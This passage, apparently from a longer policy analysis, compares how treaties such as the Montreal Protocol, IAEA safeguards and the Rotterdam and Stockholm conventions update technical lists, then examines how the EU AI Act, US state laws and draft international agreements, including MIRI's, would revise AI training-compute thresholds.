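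A difficult procedure can't explain this record, because the Board had already amended a similar list for a voluntary reporting scheme in 1994 and 1996. Politics is part of the explanation. A committee on strengthening safeguards, which met from 2005 to 2007, considered a proposal to update the annexes but could not agree on any recommendations. Goodman and Stern add that the long delay has itself made a first amendment seem a significant hurdle.

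Another reason is probably that Article 16.b does not require anyone to start an amendment. Under the ozone treaty, experts assess the controls on a fixed schedule and governments have to respond to the results in some way, but the Board can leave the nuclear annexes unchanged without ever deciding to.

Another IAEA text shows the drawback of needing each state's consent to an update. States with very little nuclear material may sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections. The Board revised the standard version in 2005, but each state with the old one had to agree to the change, whereas an automatic update would have covered them all years ago. In 2024, 15 states still had the old version, and the IAEA could draw no safeguards conclusion for any of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. EEAS, the EU's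 diplomatic service, has urged the remaining states to update or cancel their protocols.

### Whether the binding rule did the work

The ozone treaty has worked well. The United Nations (2018) expects the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of the century. Sceptics argue that the voting rule contributed little to this success, because the substitutes were affordable and developing countries were compensated for using them.

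Funding was certainly important. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty, which both had done by the end of 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. When the parties agreed in 2007 to phase out HCFCs sooner, they also promised "stable and sufficient" funding. The developing countries would probably not have agreed without that promise.

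Under the London Amendment, a developing country that cannot meet its duties because it has received too little money or technology may notify the secretariat. The parties then decide what to do, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime. Its duties therefore bind it less strictly than Article 2(9) suggests.

The argument about substitutes is weaker, because the rules helped to create them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as the negotiations got under way. A firm date that applied to every competitor made the investment safer. Still, the parties tightened the schedules most easily where industry already had an alternative. Where it did not, as with some uses of methyl bromide, the pesticide in the American court case, they allowed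 exemptions.

A binding decision doesn't ensure compliance by itself. The 1992 adjustment required Russia to stop making CFCs by 1996, but its economy had collapsed and it missed the deadline. Production ended in 2000, after foreign donors had paid to close the factories.

Cheating also became attractive where the old gas was cheaper. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the protocol had banned almost completely since 2010, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had apparently gone back to using the gas. Emissions fell after China tightened enforcement. Monitoring stations detected that someone was breaking the rule, although satellites and air samples could not identify individual factories.

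The best reading is that the ozone treaty could tighten its limits quickly because adjustments bound every party, and that governments were willing to use adjustments because funding and substitute chemicals were available. Every party also eventually ratified the amendments adopted before Kigali, so universal coverage did not depend on the power to bind a minority. But without adjustments, each tighter schedule would have applied to only some of the producers for years. No majority has imposed an adjustment on a powerful state that had both the means and the will to refuse.

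### What a dissenting state can still do

A government that dislikes an adjustment can hold up consensus and hope the others will compromise rather than vote. If it is outvoted, it can ask for an exemption where the rules allow one, or not comply. No state has withdrawn from the protocol, though any party can do so with a year's notice, starting four years after it took on the first CFC limits.

Leaving the ozone treaty is unattractive because the parties must ban trade in the controlled gases with outsiders. Under the London text, a state that hasn't accepted an amendment's controls on a gas counts as an outsider for that gas, although the parties can exempt it if it complies anyway. States that stay out of the Kigali Amendment will face the same trade ban, but only from 2033. Trade rules would have little effect, though, on a country that makes what it needs and uses it at home, as with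 whaling for a home market.

States have more room to refuse the nuclear rules, since they can decline the Additional Protocol altogether. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Saudi Arabia had not signed it, although it was planning a nuclear programme with American help (*IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Iran applied the protocol under its 2015 deal with the major powers but stopped in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal. An amendment to the protocol's annexes would not have applied to either country.

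## What comparisons between treaties show about speed and dissent

Supporters of the rival procedures disagree partly about facts. They dispute whether simplified rules make treaties change faster, whether states use their power to object often enough for it to matter, and whether a change that starts out as technical stays technical once money or security is at stake. Studying a single treaty can't settle these questions, because treaties differ in subject and membership. Comparing treaties gives better evidence, though it also has limitations.

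### The time each procedure takes

The table gives the waiting periods that each procedure requires and the time that its main example took from adoption to entry into force.

| Procedure | Periods the rules require | Main example | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express acceptance, IMO's founding convention | No deadline for two thirds to accept, then 12 months | Larger Council, 1993 | 9 years |
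| Tacit acceptance, MARPOL annexes | 6 months' circulation, at least 10 months to object, then 6 months | Fuel data rules, 2016 | 16 months |
| Majority vote with opt-out, CITES | 150 days' notice, then 90 days after the meeting | Oceanic whitetip shark, 2025 | 3 months |
| Council recommendation, chemical weapons schedules | 90 days for the Council, 90 to object, then 180 | Novichok entries, 2019 | 6 months |
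| Consensus without a treaty, Wassenaar | None | Computer speed limit, 2021 | 15 months in the United States |
| Adjustment, Montreal Protocol | 6 months' circulation, then 6 months after notification | Faster HCFC phase-out, 2007 | 8 months |
| Board decision, nuclear annexes | 4 months after adoption | None | Never used |

Express acceptance is clearly the slowest procedure. The others differ in speed mostly because their drafters chose different waiting periods, so their speeds are little help in judging which procedure handles disagreement best.

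The last column also leaves out the time before adoption, which is much of the total for contested changes. The novichok entries took 13 months from proposal to adoption. The Kigali Amendment took seven years, and the Net-Zero Framework has not been adopted.

Comparisons within one treaty system are more reliable. The ozone treaty's adjustments took effect much sooner than amendments adopted at the same meetings. Changes to the SOLAS annex began to enter into force once governments replaced express acceptance with tacit acceptance. Neither comparison is perfect. The ozone amendments, for example, dealt with new gases and were probably harder to accept. But each treaty's membership and general subject stayed much the same, so the procedure very likely explains a good part of the difference.

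### What the statistical studies counted

Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, read 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015 and found amendment rules in 335 of them. Many treaties have separate rules for annexes, so they counted 491 procedures, which they sorted by who can stop a change and who can stay out of it.

| Type of procedure | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
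|---|---|---|---|
| Every party must consent | 33.8% | 8 | 0.87 |
| Any party can prevent adoption, but not entry into force for the others | 20.4% | 13 | 0.62 |
| A majority adopts, and each party can stay out | 39.3% | 38 | 2.75 |
| A majority adopts, and no party can stay out and keep the old rules | 6.1% | 30 | 1.40 |
| No amendment rules | | 6 | 0.10 |

Treaties with amendment rules averaged 1.42 amendments, 14 times as many as treaties without them. Among treaties amended at least once, the average was 5.58 with rules and 2.33 without. Dividing the overall averages by these figures implies that parties had amended only about a quarter of the treaties with rules and about 4% of the others. A few very active treaties, such as SOLAS and MARPOL, can therefore raise the average for a whole type.

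Treaties that use majority voting with an opt-out have the most amendments, about twice as many as those that use majority voting without one. This fits the argument that a majority can act more easily when outvoted parties can opt out. But these treaties also have the most parties, and a treaty with many parties is more likely to have a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. Bélanger and Morin present their figures as descriptive and do not claim that the voting rules caused the amendments.

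Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, tried to allow for such differences. They recorded how long it took the parties to 371 environmental treaties, concluded between 1945 and 2015, to add a first protocol or amendment, and then each later one. Their model estimates how much each feature of a treaty raises or lowers the chance of a change at any given moment. It accounts for the treaty's subject, the number of signatories, how much it restricts and how far apart its members are politically.

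Treaties with clauses on amendments or additions changed at about twice the rate of treaties without them. For amendments alone, the rate was about five times as high. This is better evidence than a simple average, but the main variable only records whether a treaty has such a clause, so it can't show whether tacit acceptance is faster than express acceptance. A count of amendments also doesn't show how long each one took.

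In an older study of the rules alone, *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, Boockmann and Thurner (2002) coded 400 texts, made up of 102 treaties and 298 protocols, annexes and other supplements. They chose texts that experts considered important, so the sample is not random. A rule that brings amendments into force unless states object applied to 2.9% of the main texts, 17.2% of the annexes and 70.8% of the appendices to annexes. The last figure rests on only 24 texts, but states are clearly more willing to treat silence as consent for texts lower in the hierarchy.

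Boockmann and Thurner found that the rules had become less flexible since the 1970s, and suggested that this was because newer treaties require costly investments that states want to protect from later majority votes. Bélanger and Morin, however, found no trend in the type of procedure. The difference may come from the samples, because Boockmann and Thurner counted every annex as a separate text, which gives more weight to treaties with many annexes.

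### Why easy rules and easy changes go together

Comparisons between treaty procedures face a selection problem, because states choose their procedures and probably choose easy ones for matters on which they already agree. Suppose states make ten changes that nobody opposes, each of which takes a year under any rule, and ten contested changes that take eight years each. If they use tacit acceptance for the first ten and express acceptance for the rest, tacit acceptance will look eight times as fast even though it saved no time.

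The literature on treaty design gives good reason to think that treaties with easy amendment rules differ from other treaties before anyone proposes an amendment. Koremenos, an American political scientist, studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she argues that states fit the details of an agreement to the problem they face. Her earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also tested a random sample from these fields and found that states facing more uncertainty make more use of agreements with an end date. That finding is about duration, not amendment, but it shows the same kind of deliberate choice. Marcoux (2009), in *Institutional Flexibility in the Design of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, likewise argues that negotiators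 choose different kinds of flexibility for different environmental problems.

Some treaties in Bélanger and Morin's survey of 491 amendment procedures can bind states that disagree with a change, but they restrict this power. The International Plant Protection Convention lets two thirds of its parties bind the rest only if the amendment creates no new obligations. Under the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, an amendment can bind a state that never accepted it, but each of the original parties, which had nuclear weapons, has a veto. Bélanger and Morin found a few treaties that let a majority impose important changes on everyone, but none had ever been amended this way. Their survey covers amendments, so it may leave out the strongest counterexample, the ozone treaty's adjustments.

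The choice of rule also varies with the members' power. Rules that require every party's consent are more common in treaties where one member is much richer than the others, and the United States and Russia are more often parties to treaties with such rules. China is more often party to treaties that let a majority adopt changes and let the minority stay out of them, partly because it mostly joins treaties with many members.

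Laurens and colleagues, however, found that treaties changed more often when their members had divergent political preferences and when they restricted more activities. We would expect the opposite if states amended treaties only on matters they agreed about. But the study measures preferences by votes in the UN General Assembly, and governments that disagree about the Middle East may still agree about sulphur. The researchers also acknowledge that the same unobserved conditions could lead states both to write flexible treaties and to amend them.

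To settle the question of speed, researchers would need to find treaties that changed their procedure while their subject and members stayed the same, and then date every proposal, including those that never reached a vote. Few treaties have changed in this way, so the next best method is to compare two treaties with different rules but nearly the same members.

### Two chemical treaties with mostly the same members

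The Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions come closest to a controlled comparison. Most governments belong to both, and since 2013 the two conferences of the parties have met together in Geneva, usually every two years. Each convention has an expert committee that reviews chemicals and recommends which to list.

The Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions differ in how parties decide to list a chemical. Adding one to Rotterdam's Annex III takes consensus, and the decision binds every party from the date specified in it. Under Stockholm, three quarters of the parties present and voting can add a chemical if efforts at consensus fail. The listing takes effect a year after the parties receive formal notice, except for states that opt out or that have insisted on ratifying each new entry.

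| Joint meetings | Added under Stockholm | Added under Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 | 4 |
| 2015 | 3 | 1 |
| 2017 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 16 |

By this count, which includes a few wider versions of existing Rotterdam entries, consensus has not reduced the number of listings, even though it gives every party a veto. But seven of Rotterdam's 16 additions were chemicals that Stockholm had already listed or was listing at the same meetings. Their makers had already lost the more important argument over the Stockholm listing, so they had little reason to fight a rule about informing importers.

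The difference appears with contested chemicals. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a cancer-causing mineral fibre used in cement roofing and pipes. Rotterdam's committee recommended listing it in 2005, but the parties failed to do so at all ten ordinary meetings from 2006 to 2025. The other five forms of asbestos are on the list.

Listing chrysotile asbestos would require exporters to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it, but would not ban it. Even so, a changing group of producers and users has objected, including Canada, Russia, Kazakhstan, India and Zimbabwe at various times. In 2011 India dropped its opposition during the meeting, but Canada then refused to agree. Canada has since banned asbestos and now supports the listing, but other countries still object, and under the consensus rule that is enough to block it.

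Some blocked chemicals are eventually listed. In 2025, Rotterdam's parties listed the insecticide carbosulfan, which they had first considered in 2017, and a concentrated form of the insecticide fenthion, which they had first considered in 2015. They did not agree to list endosulfan, also an insecticide, in 2008, but did so in June 2011, two months after it was listed under Stockholm.

The parties to the Stockholm Convention seem to have eventually listed every chemical their committee recommended, and they have rarely needed to vote. In 2015, India opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and the parties voted 94 to 2 to list it, with 8 abstentions. A government that knows it can be outvoted has good reason to bargain for an exemption instead of holding out.

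The closest comparison comes from the two treaties' 2025 meetings. Parties to the Stockholm Convention listed chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, for elimination with some exemptions. Parties to the Rotterdam Convention did not list it, although a listing there would have required much less of them.

Governments have tried to change Rotterdam's consensus rule. In 2017 a group of African countries proposed letting three quarters of the parties list a chemical when consensus fails. In 2023 a group that included Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a second list for chemicals that met the criteria but that the parties could not agree to add to Annex III. Neither proposal succeeded, and the rule was still in place after the 2025 meetings.

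The obstacle is partly legal. Three quarters of the voting parties can adopt an amendment to the convention's main text, but they can't add a chemical to the list. An amendment to the main text would enter into force only after three quarters of the parties had accepted it, and only for those parties. The parties can also add a new annex by vote, as they did in 2019, when they set up a compliance committee by 120 votes to 6.

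This comparison still cannot isolate the effect of voting. Stockholm offers exemptions and lets states stay out of a listing, while a Rotterdam listing binds every party. A government that dislikes a chemical's listing therefore has less to lose under Stockholm. The treaties also cover different substances, and chrysotile could not go on Stockholm's lists because it is a mineral. Consensus seems to work about as well as voting for chemicals that few governments want to defend, and much worse for the rest. If Rotterdam adopted majority voting without adding an opt-out, it would be clearer how much of that difference is due to voting and how much to Stockholm's exemptions and opt-outs.

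### How much objections matter

Formal objections are rare in most of these treaties. One could conclude that the right to object is mostly a formality.

The number of objections is a poor measure of their importance. Sponsors may drop proposals that they expect to fail, as in the IMO's committees. Who objects matters more than the number of objections, as the whaling moratorium showed.

The gaps can become large under the Stockholm Convention. According to Bélanger and Morin, Australia had accepted none of 20 newly listed substances at the time of their survey, India eight and China 11. All three had chosen to be bound only by entries they ratify, so the figures reflect both opposition and slow paperwork. In either case, the country is not bound by the new listing.

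Opt-outs also leave a disproportionately large share of the relationships between parties under the old rules. A treaty with six parties has 15 pairs of states that owe each other duties. If one party opts out of an amendment, the old text still governs five of those pairs. If two opt out, it governs nine, so a third of the parties can keep 60% of the pairs under the old text. This matters most where duties run between pairs of states, as with trade permits. For a pollutant that spreads everywhere, the dissenters' share of emissions is a better measure of the opt-outs' effect.

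*Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2008) describes a trade-off in binding states that object. A treaty that binds only the states that agree to it will leave out some of the states causing the problem, but states bound against their will may not comply. Helfer argues that the trade-off disappears where a state does best by complying once the others do. The ozone treaty's trade ban comes close to creating that situation, because a country outside the rules loses its suppliers and customers. Chrysotile doesn't fit as well, since a producer with a large home market loses little by refusing.

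Helfer's argument suggests that the right to object should matter least where complying already serves a state's interests, and most where a state can gain by breaking the rule on its own. To test this, researchers would need early drafts and negotiators' records to identify changes that sponsors dropped because they expected an objection. They would also need to know whether outvoted states later complied, which published treaty records seldom show.

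### Whether technical changes stay technical

The Net-Zero Framework is the clearest example of a technical procedure that broke down once large sums were involved, but money alone does not explain the breakdown. The faster HCFC phase-out forced an industry to replace its main product, and the Atlantic emission control area will raise shipowners' fuel costs, yet both passed as ordinary updates.

The statistics are also evidence against a simple link between money and deadlock. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper on 647 environmental treaties, finds that treaties with provisions restricting economic activity have more amendments. The paper suggests that such provisions give interest groups a reason to press for further commitments. A company that has already paid for a cleaner process may want its competitors to face the same rule. But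 minor corrections also count as amendments, so a treaty could have many amendments and still be deadlocked over its most important number.

The outcome seems to depend on who pays and whether they get anything in return. Developing countries received funding for the HCFC phase-out, and every producer faced a deadline. Opponents of the shipping framework expected to lose and had a powerful government on their side. Few countries defend chrysotile, but listing it would directly hurt their exports, and nobody has offered to compensate them.

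Security treaties are harder to judge because there are fewer cases. Russia accepted the novichok entries after winning additions of its own, but American senators refused to treat a new line between types of missile defence as a technical matter. Drafters usually exclude the most sensitive subjects from the easy procedure in advance, as they did with challenge inspections in the chemical weapons treaty. The changes made through that procedure are therefore a poor guide to how states would behave if a majority could decide something vital.

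In *COPing with Consent* (2002), Brunnée, a Canadian scholar of international law, observes that conferences of parties to environmental treaties make many rules without each state's formal consent. She argues that these rules influence states largely because states took part in making them and regard the process as legitimate, so legal authority alone may not be enough. This helps explain the shipping dispute. MARPOL's parties had consented to tacit acceptance decades earlier, but some did not accept that this consent covered a charge on emissions, and the IMO's legal advice did not persuade them.

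Brunnée's account is difficult to test after the fact, because almost any failed change can be attributed to a lack of legitimacy. A better test would take a sample of proposed changes from several treaties and estimate, before debate begins, what each would cost and which states would pay. Researchers could then record which proposals led a government to challenge the procedure itself. If expensive changes with evenly shared costs drew no such challenge, but cheaper changes whose costs fell on one state did, the distribution of costs would be the better explanation. If governments challenged the procedure even when they had little to lose, that would support Brunnée's account.

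## How AI laws and draft agreements would change their own thresholds

No treaty yet limits AI by training compute or by capability, but a few laws contain compute thresholds, and researchers have drafted international agreements with much stricter ones. Like the older treaties, these laws and drafts need a way to update their thresholds. Several let a small body make the changes instead of requiring every state or legislature to accept each new number.

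### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 51, the law presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The training run of 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the first section would exceed this threshold.

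The AI Act allows developers to cross the threshold but gives them extra duties when they do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes these duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm than it would in a treaty that relied on the threshold alone.

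Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a rule it makes under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council of member governments. Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act and notifies both institutions. The act enters into force only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can reject the new threshold but can't substitute one of their own.

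This is tacit acceptance with a blocking objection, much like the EU's procedure for its export control list. Unlike under the maritime conventions, a single government cannot opt out, and it can block a change only by persuading enough of the others. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it sooner.

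No known delegated act has changed the 10<sup>25</sup> figure. Article 51 sets no timetable for reviewing the figure, so the Commission can leave it unchanged without formally deciding to, as the IAEA's Board has done with the nuclear annexes.

### Why the European number might go up

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They think it works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the present figure would also catch many from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, for dates up to August 2026, ran from 25 to about 2,000. A regulator could not plan its staffing on a range that wide, and a number near the top would overwhelm the office that assesses the models.

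Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on what it is for. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it, and so is the chance that society learns to cope with models that once seemed dangerous. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because it would then cover many old models. They prefer that regulators use other tools for small models that turn out to be powerful.

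The study describes several ways to change the threshold, including a formula that ties it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's size. If that run used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold would become 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> without a vote. But developers couldn't plan around a threshold set this way, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose.

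Reviews at fixed intervals are more predictable, but companies can time their projects around them. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, or slightly more than double every six months, so a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for a doubling. Continuous assessment by an expert body allows faster updates, but it needs permanent staff and leaves companies less certain about the rules.

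The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, but its detailed chapter leans towards continuous assessment. The two could be combined, and the study suggests adding an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. It also recommends that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, because a training run takes two to six months and developers should know the rules before starting one. These are the views of outside experts, and the Commission has not adopted them.

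No adjustment to a compute threshold would help if developers began to get most of their gains by training existing models further with little additional compute. Models would become more capable while their total compute barely rose. Erben and colleagues accept that this would defeat compute thresholds altogether, but they saw no sign of it when they wrote.

The rules for counting compute can also shift the limit. Suppose a developer builds one large model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The total is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nine times the EU threshold, if regulators add the ten together, but the model falls below the threshold if they count only the largest. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, although they admit that a developer could use this to hide compute. The Commission has dealt with the scope of developers' duties in guidelines,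 which are not delegated acts, so the Parliament and the Council have no right under Article 97 to object to them.

### American laws

The early American examples reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) left threshold updates to officials. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and let the Secretary of Commerce revise the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have started at the same figure and let the state's Government Operations Agency change it, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

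SB 53, the law that California did pass in 2025, delegates less and keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the statute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the law's definitions, including the one that contains the threshold. The threshold changes only if the legislature passes a new law. New York's RAISE Act also puts a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in the statute, and changing it would apparently take another act of the legislature.

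This is the domestic version of express acceptance, and it is less of a problem here than among states. One legislature can pass a law in a few months if it wants to, without waiting for a hundred others. The laws also mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a late update would leave some models less closely watched but would not permit anything the law was meant to ban.

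### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty, with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues write that they are not well versed in international law, and they call their numbers guesses.

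Article II requires a developer to count its operations either as a raw total or as their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Operations at lower precision therefore count in full, and those at higher precision count as more than one each.

Article IV bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It also bans using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train a finished model, including any model that existed before the agreement. Many of those existing models were trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but a ban on using them would be unenforceable because their developers have released some of them publicly. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

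The ban is strict by current standards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the limit. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. MIRI says it would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that it may be too late by the time anyone can test for them. It calls 10<sup>24</sup> a gamble because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need.

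Article V supports the limits by requiring owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that language model training usually achieves 20% to 60% of the rated speed, so at 40% the same run would take five years.

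### Thirty days, then two vetoes

Article III sets out who can change these numbers. It creates a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, and an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. The Director-General may immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the clusters that must be declared, and the boundaries of restricted research "where inaction poses a security risk". A change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each Council member has a veto.

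Suppose the Director-General learns of a new training method that makes runs of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP dangerous. In response, the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Every such run in the member states must stop at once. If the United States and China both approve the change within thirty days, the new threshold stays. If either refuses or does not answer, the old threshold returns and the runs may resume.

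The practical reason for this speed is that, with even a month's notice, a developer could finish a run at the old limit before the new one applied. A thousand H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. None of the treaties in the earlier sections lets one official change a limit for every party without delay.

Article III does not define a security risk, so the Director-General evidently decides what counts as one. It also does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue the same change after the thirty days run out, which would turn a temporary power into a lasting one. The Council can recall the Director-General, but its decisions need consensus, so one of the two governments probably couldn't do it alone.

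The rule for non-urgent changes is less clear. Article IV lets the technical body modify the thresholds under the procedure in Article III, and Article XIV makes its changes to technical definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power". This could mean that a non-urgent change stands unless a member vetoes it. Silence would then let the change stand, whereas it ends an urgent one. But Article III also says that the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that somebody has to approve them. Negotiators would need to settle this, because a government that wanted to avoid responsibility for a decision might well stay silent.

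The vetoes can block tighter limits as well as looser ones, though Scher and colleagues present them as protection against pressure to relax the limits. If better algorithms made 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP too permissive, the United States or China could block a lower threshold, as any member can at Wassenaar. The thirty-day power would only delay this problem.

The tests in Article XIII are meant to give the Council evidence for its decision. The technical body may evaluate models trained within the limits and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need to change. If a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP did unexpectedly well on a dangerous task, that would be a reason to lower the compute threshold for the ban. The legal limit would still be based on compute rather than capability.

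### States outside the Council

The other parties have no vote on these decisions. The Council may invite some of them to its debates and can admit new members, but a state outside the Council has no right to object to a new threshold or opt out of it.

Article XIV goes further and allows the Council alone to amend the main text. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree, though the Council must circulate the proposal to all the parties with an explanation. The parties may recommend amendments, but the Council may ignore them. Every three years the Council must hold a review conference open to all the parties, but the article gives the conference no power to change anything.

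A treaty may lawfully depart this far from the Vienna Convention's default. But a state that joined would be agreeing in advance to let two governments it may not trust change its basic duties as well as the numerical thresholds. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board is much larger and can't rewrite the treaties it applies.

The commentary on Article XIV mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention's simpler procedure for technical changes and suggests that "similar language could be added" to the MIRI draft. The draft does not yet include such a procedure, and its resemblance to the convention is limited. Any party to the convention can send a change to the full conference by objecting to it, and the draft has no equivalent.

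A state unhappy with a threshold could withdraw under Article XV, but it must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face what the draft calls protective actions, including military strikes, if others had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. An outvoted state that leaves the ozone treaty loses trade in the controlled gases, while a state that left this agreement would lose the industry itself. The right to withdraw therefore gives a small state very little bargaining power over a threshold.

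### The version published with the book

A related draft treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article IV, on training, has the same numbers but divides power differently. An agency called the ISIA would run the treaty.

| Question | Draft published with the book | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may modify the thresholds? | The agency's Technical Secretariat | The technical body, and the Director-General alone in urgent cases |
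| How does a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP get approval? | Automatically after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency asks for more time | In writing, from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Who can grant exemptions, for example for medical technology? | The agency, with two thirds of the Executive Council | The technical body, unless a Council member vetoes it |
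| Who sees information about declared runs? | The agency, which shares it only if it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |

The change in the second row replaces tacit approval of individual training runs with express approval. Under the version on the book's website, a run could go ahead if an overworked agency did nothing, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. Under the later version, inaction by either government stops the run. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's project indefinitely, and an American inspector could do the same in China. This might keep both sides reasonable, or it might halt all medium-sized training.

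The commentary on the November draft still describes runs in the middle band as needing reporting "but not approval", which contradicts the changed clause. This wording may be left over from an earlier text.

The two-thirds rule in the third row makes sense only for a council with several members, so the book's version was evidently meant for a broader council. The November draft reduced the number of governments that must agree, on the reasoning that fewer decision-makers can respond faster, which is probably true when the two governments agree.

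### A threshold that starts an audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a softer agreement, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A compute threshold would decide which projects need close oversight but would not ban any of them. For projects above the threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

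Under this design, much of the power lies in decisions about individual models. A threshold set somewhat too low would cause unnecessary audits but would not stop useful projects. Dangerous models could still escape scrutiny if the threshold were too high, so it would need updating as algorithms improved.

The tests are the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe. The burden of proof therefore works much like a fallback rule, since unclear evidence would let development continue under Righetti's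 approach but stop it under Miotti and Wasil's.

Earlier proposals in the same review would start regulating at very different thresholds. Miotti and Wasil propose 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, Trager and colleagues 10<sup>24</sup>, and the campaign group PauseAI 10<sup>25</sup>. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10<sup>23</sup> and would ban all models above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

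Proposals also differ on how often to revise thresholds. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Governments could hardly negotiate that often, so in practice they would have to delegate the revisions to officials.

### When to let the limit rise

Most of these texts focus on keeping a limit strict enough. In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke asks when the parties should relax a limit. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute and would raise the cap in steps as the risks came under control. He found that none of the earlier agreements he examined, including START and the ozone treaty, names specific conditions for ending it. They mostly regulate how an unhappy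 state may leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a limit by how accurately they track the risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a precedent. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. If the limit ended once serious incidents stopped, anyone who wanted to keep it would be tempted to cause one. Finke rates progress in safety research and in society's preparations highest for accuracy, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

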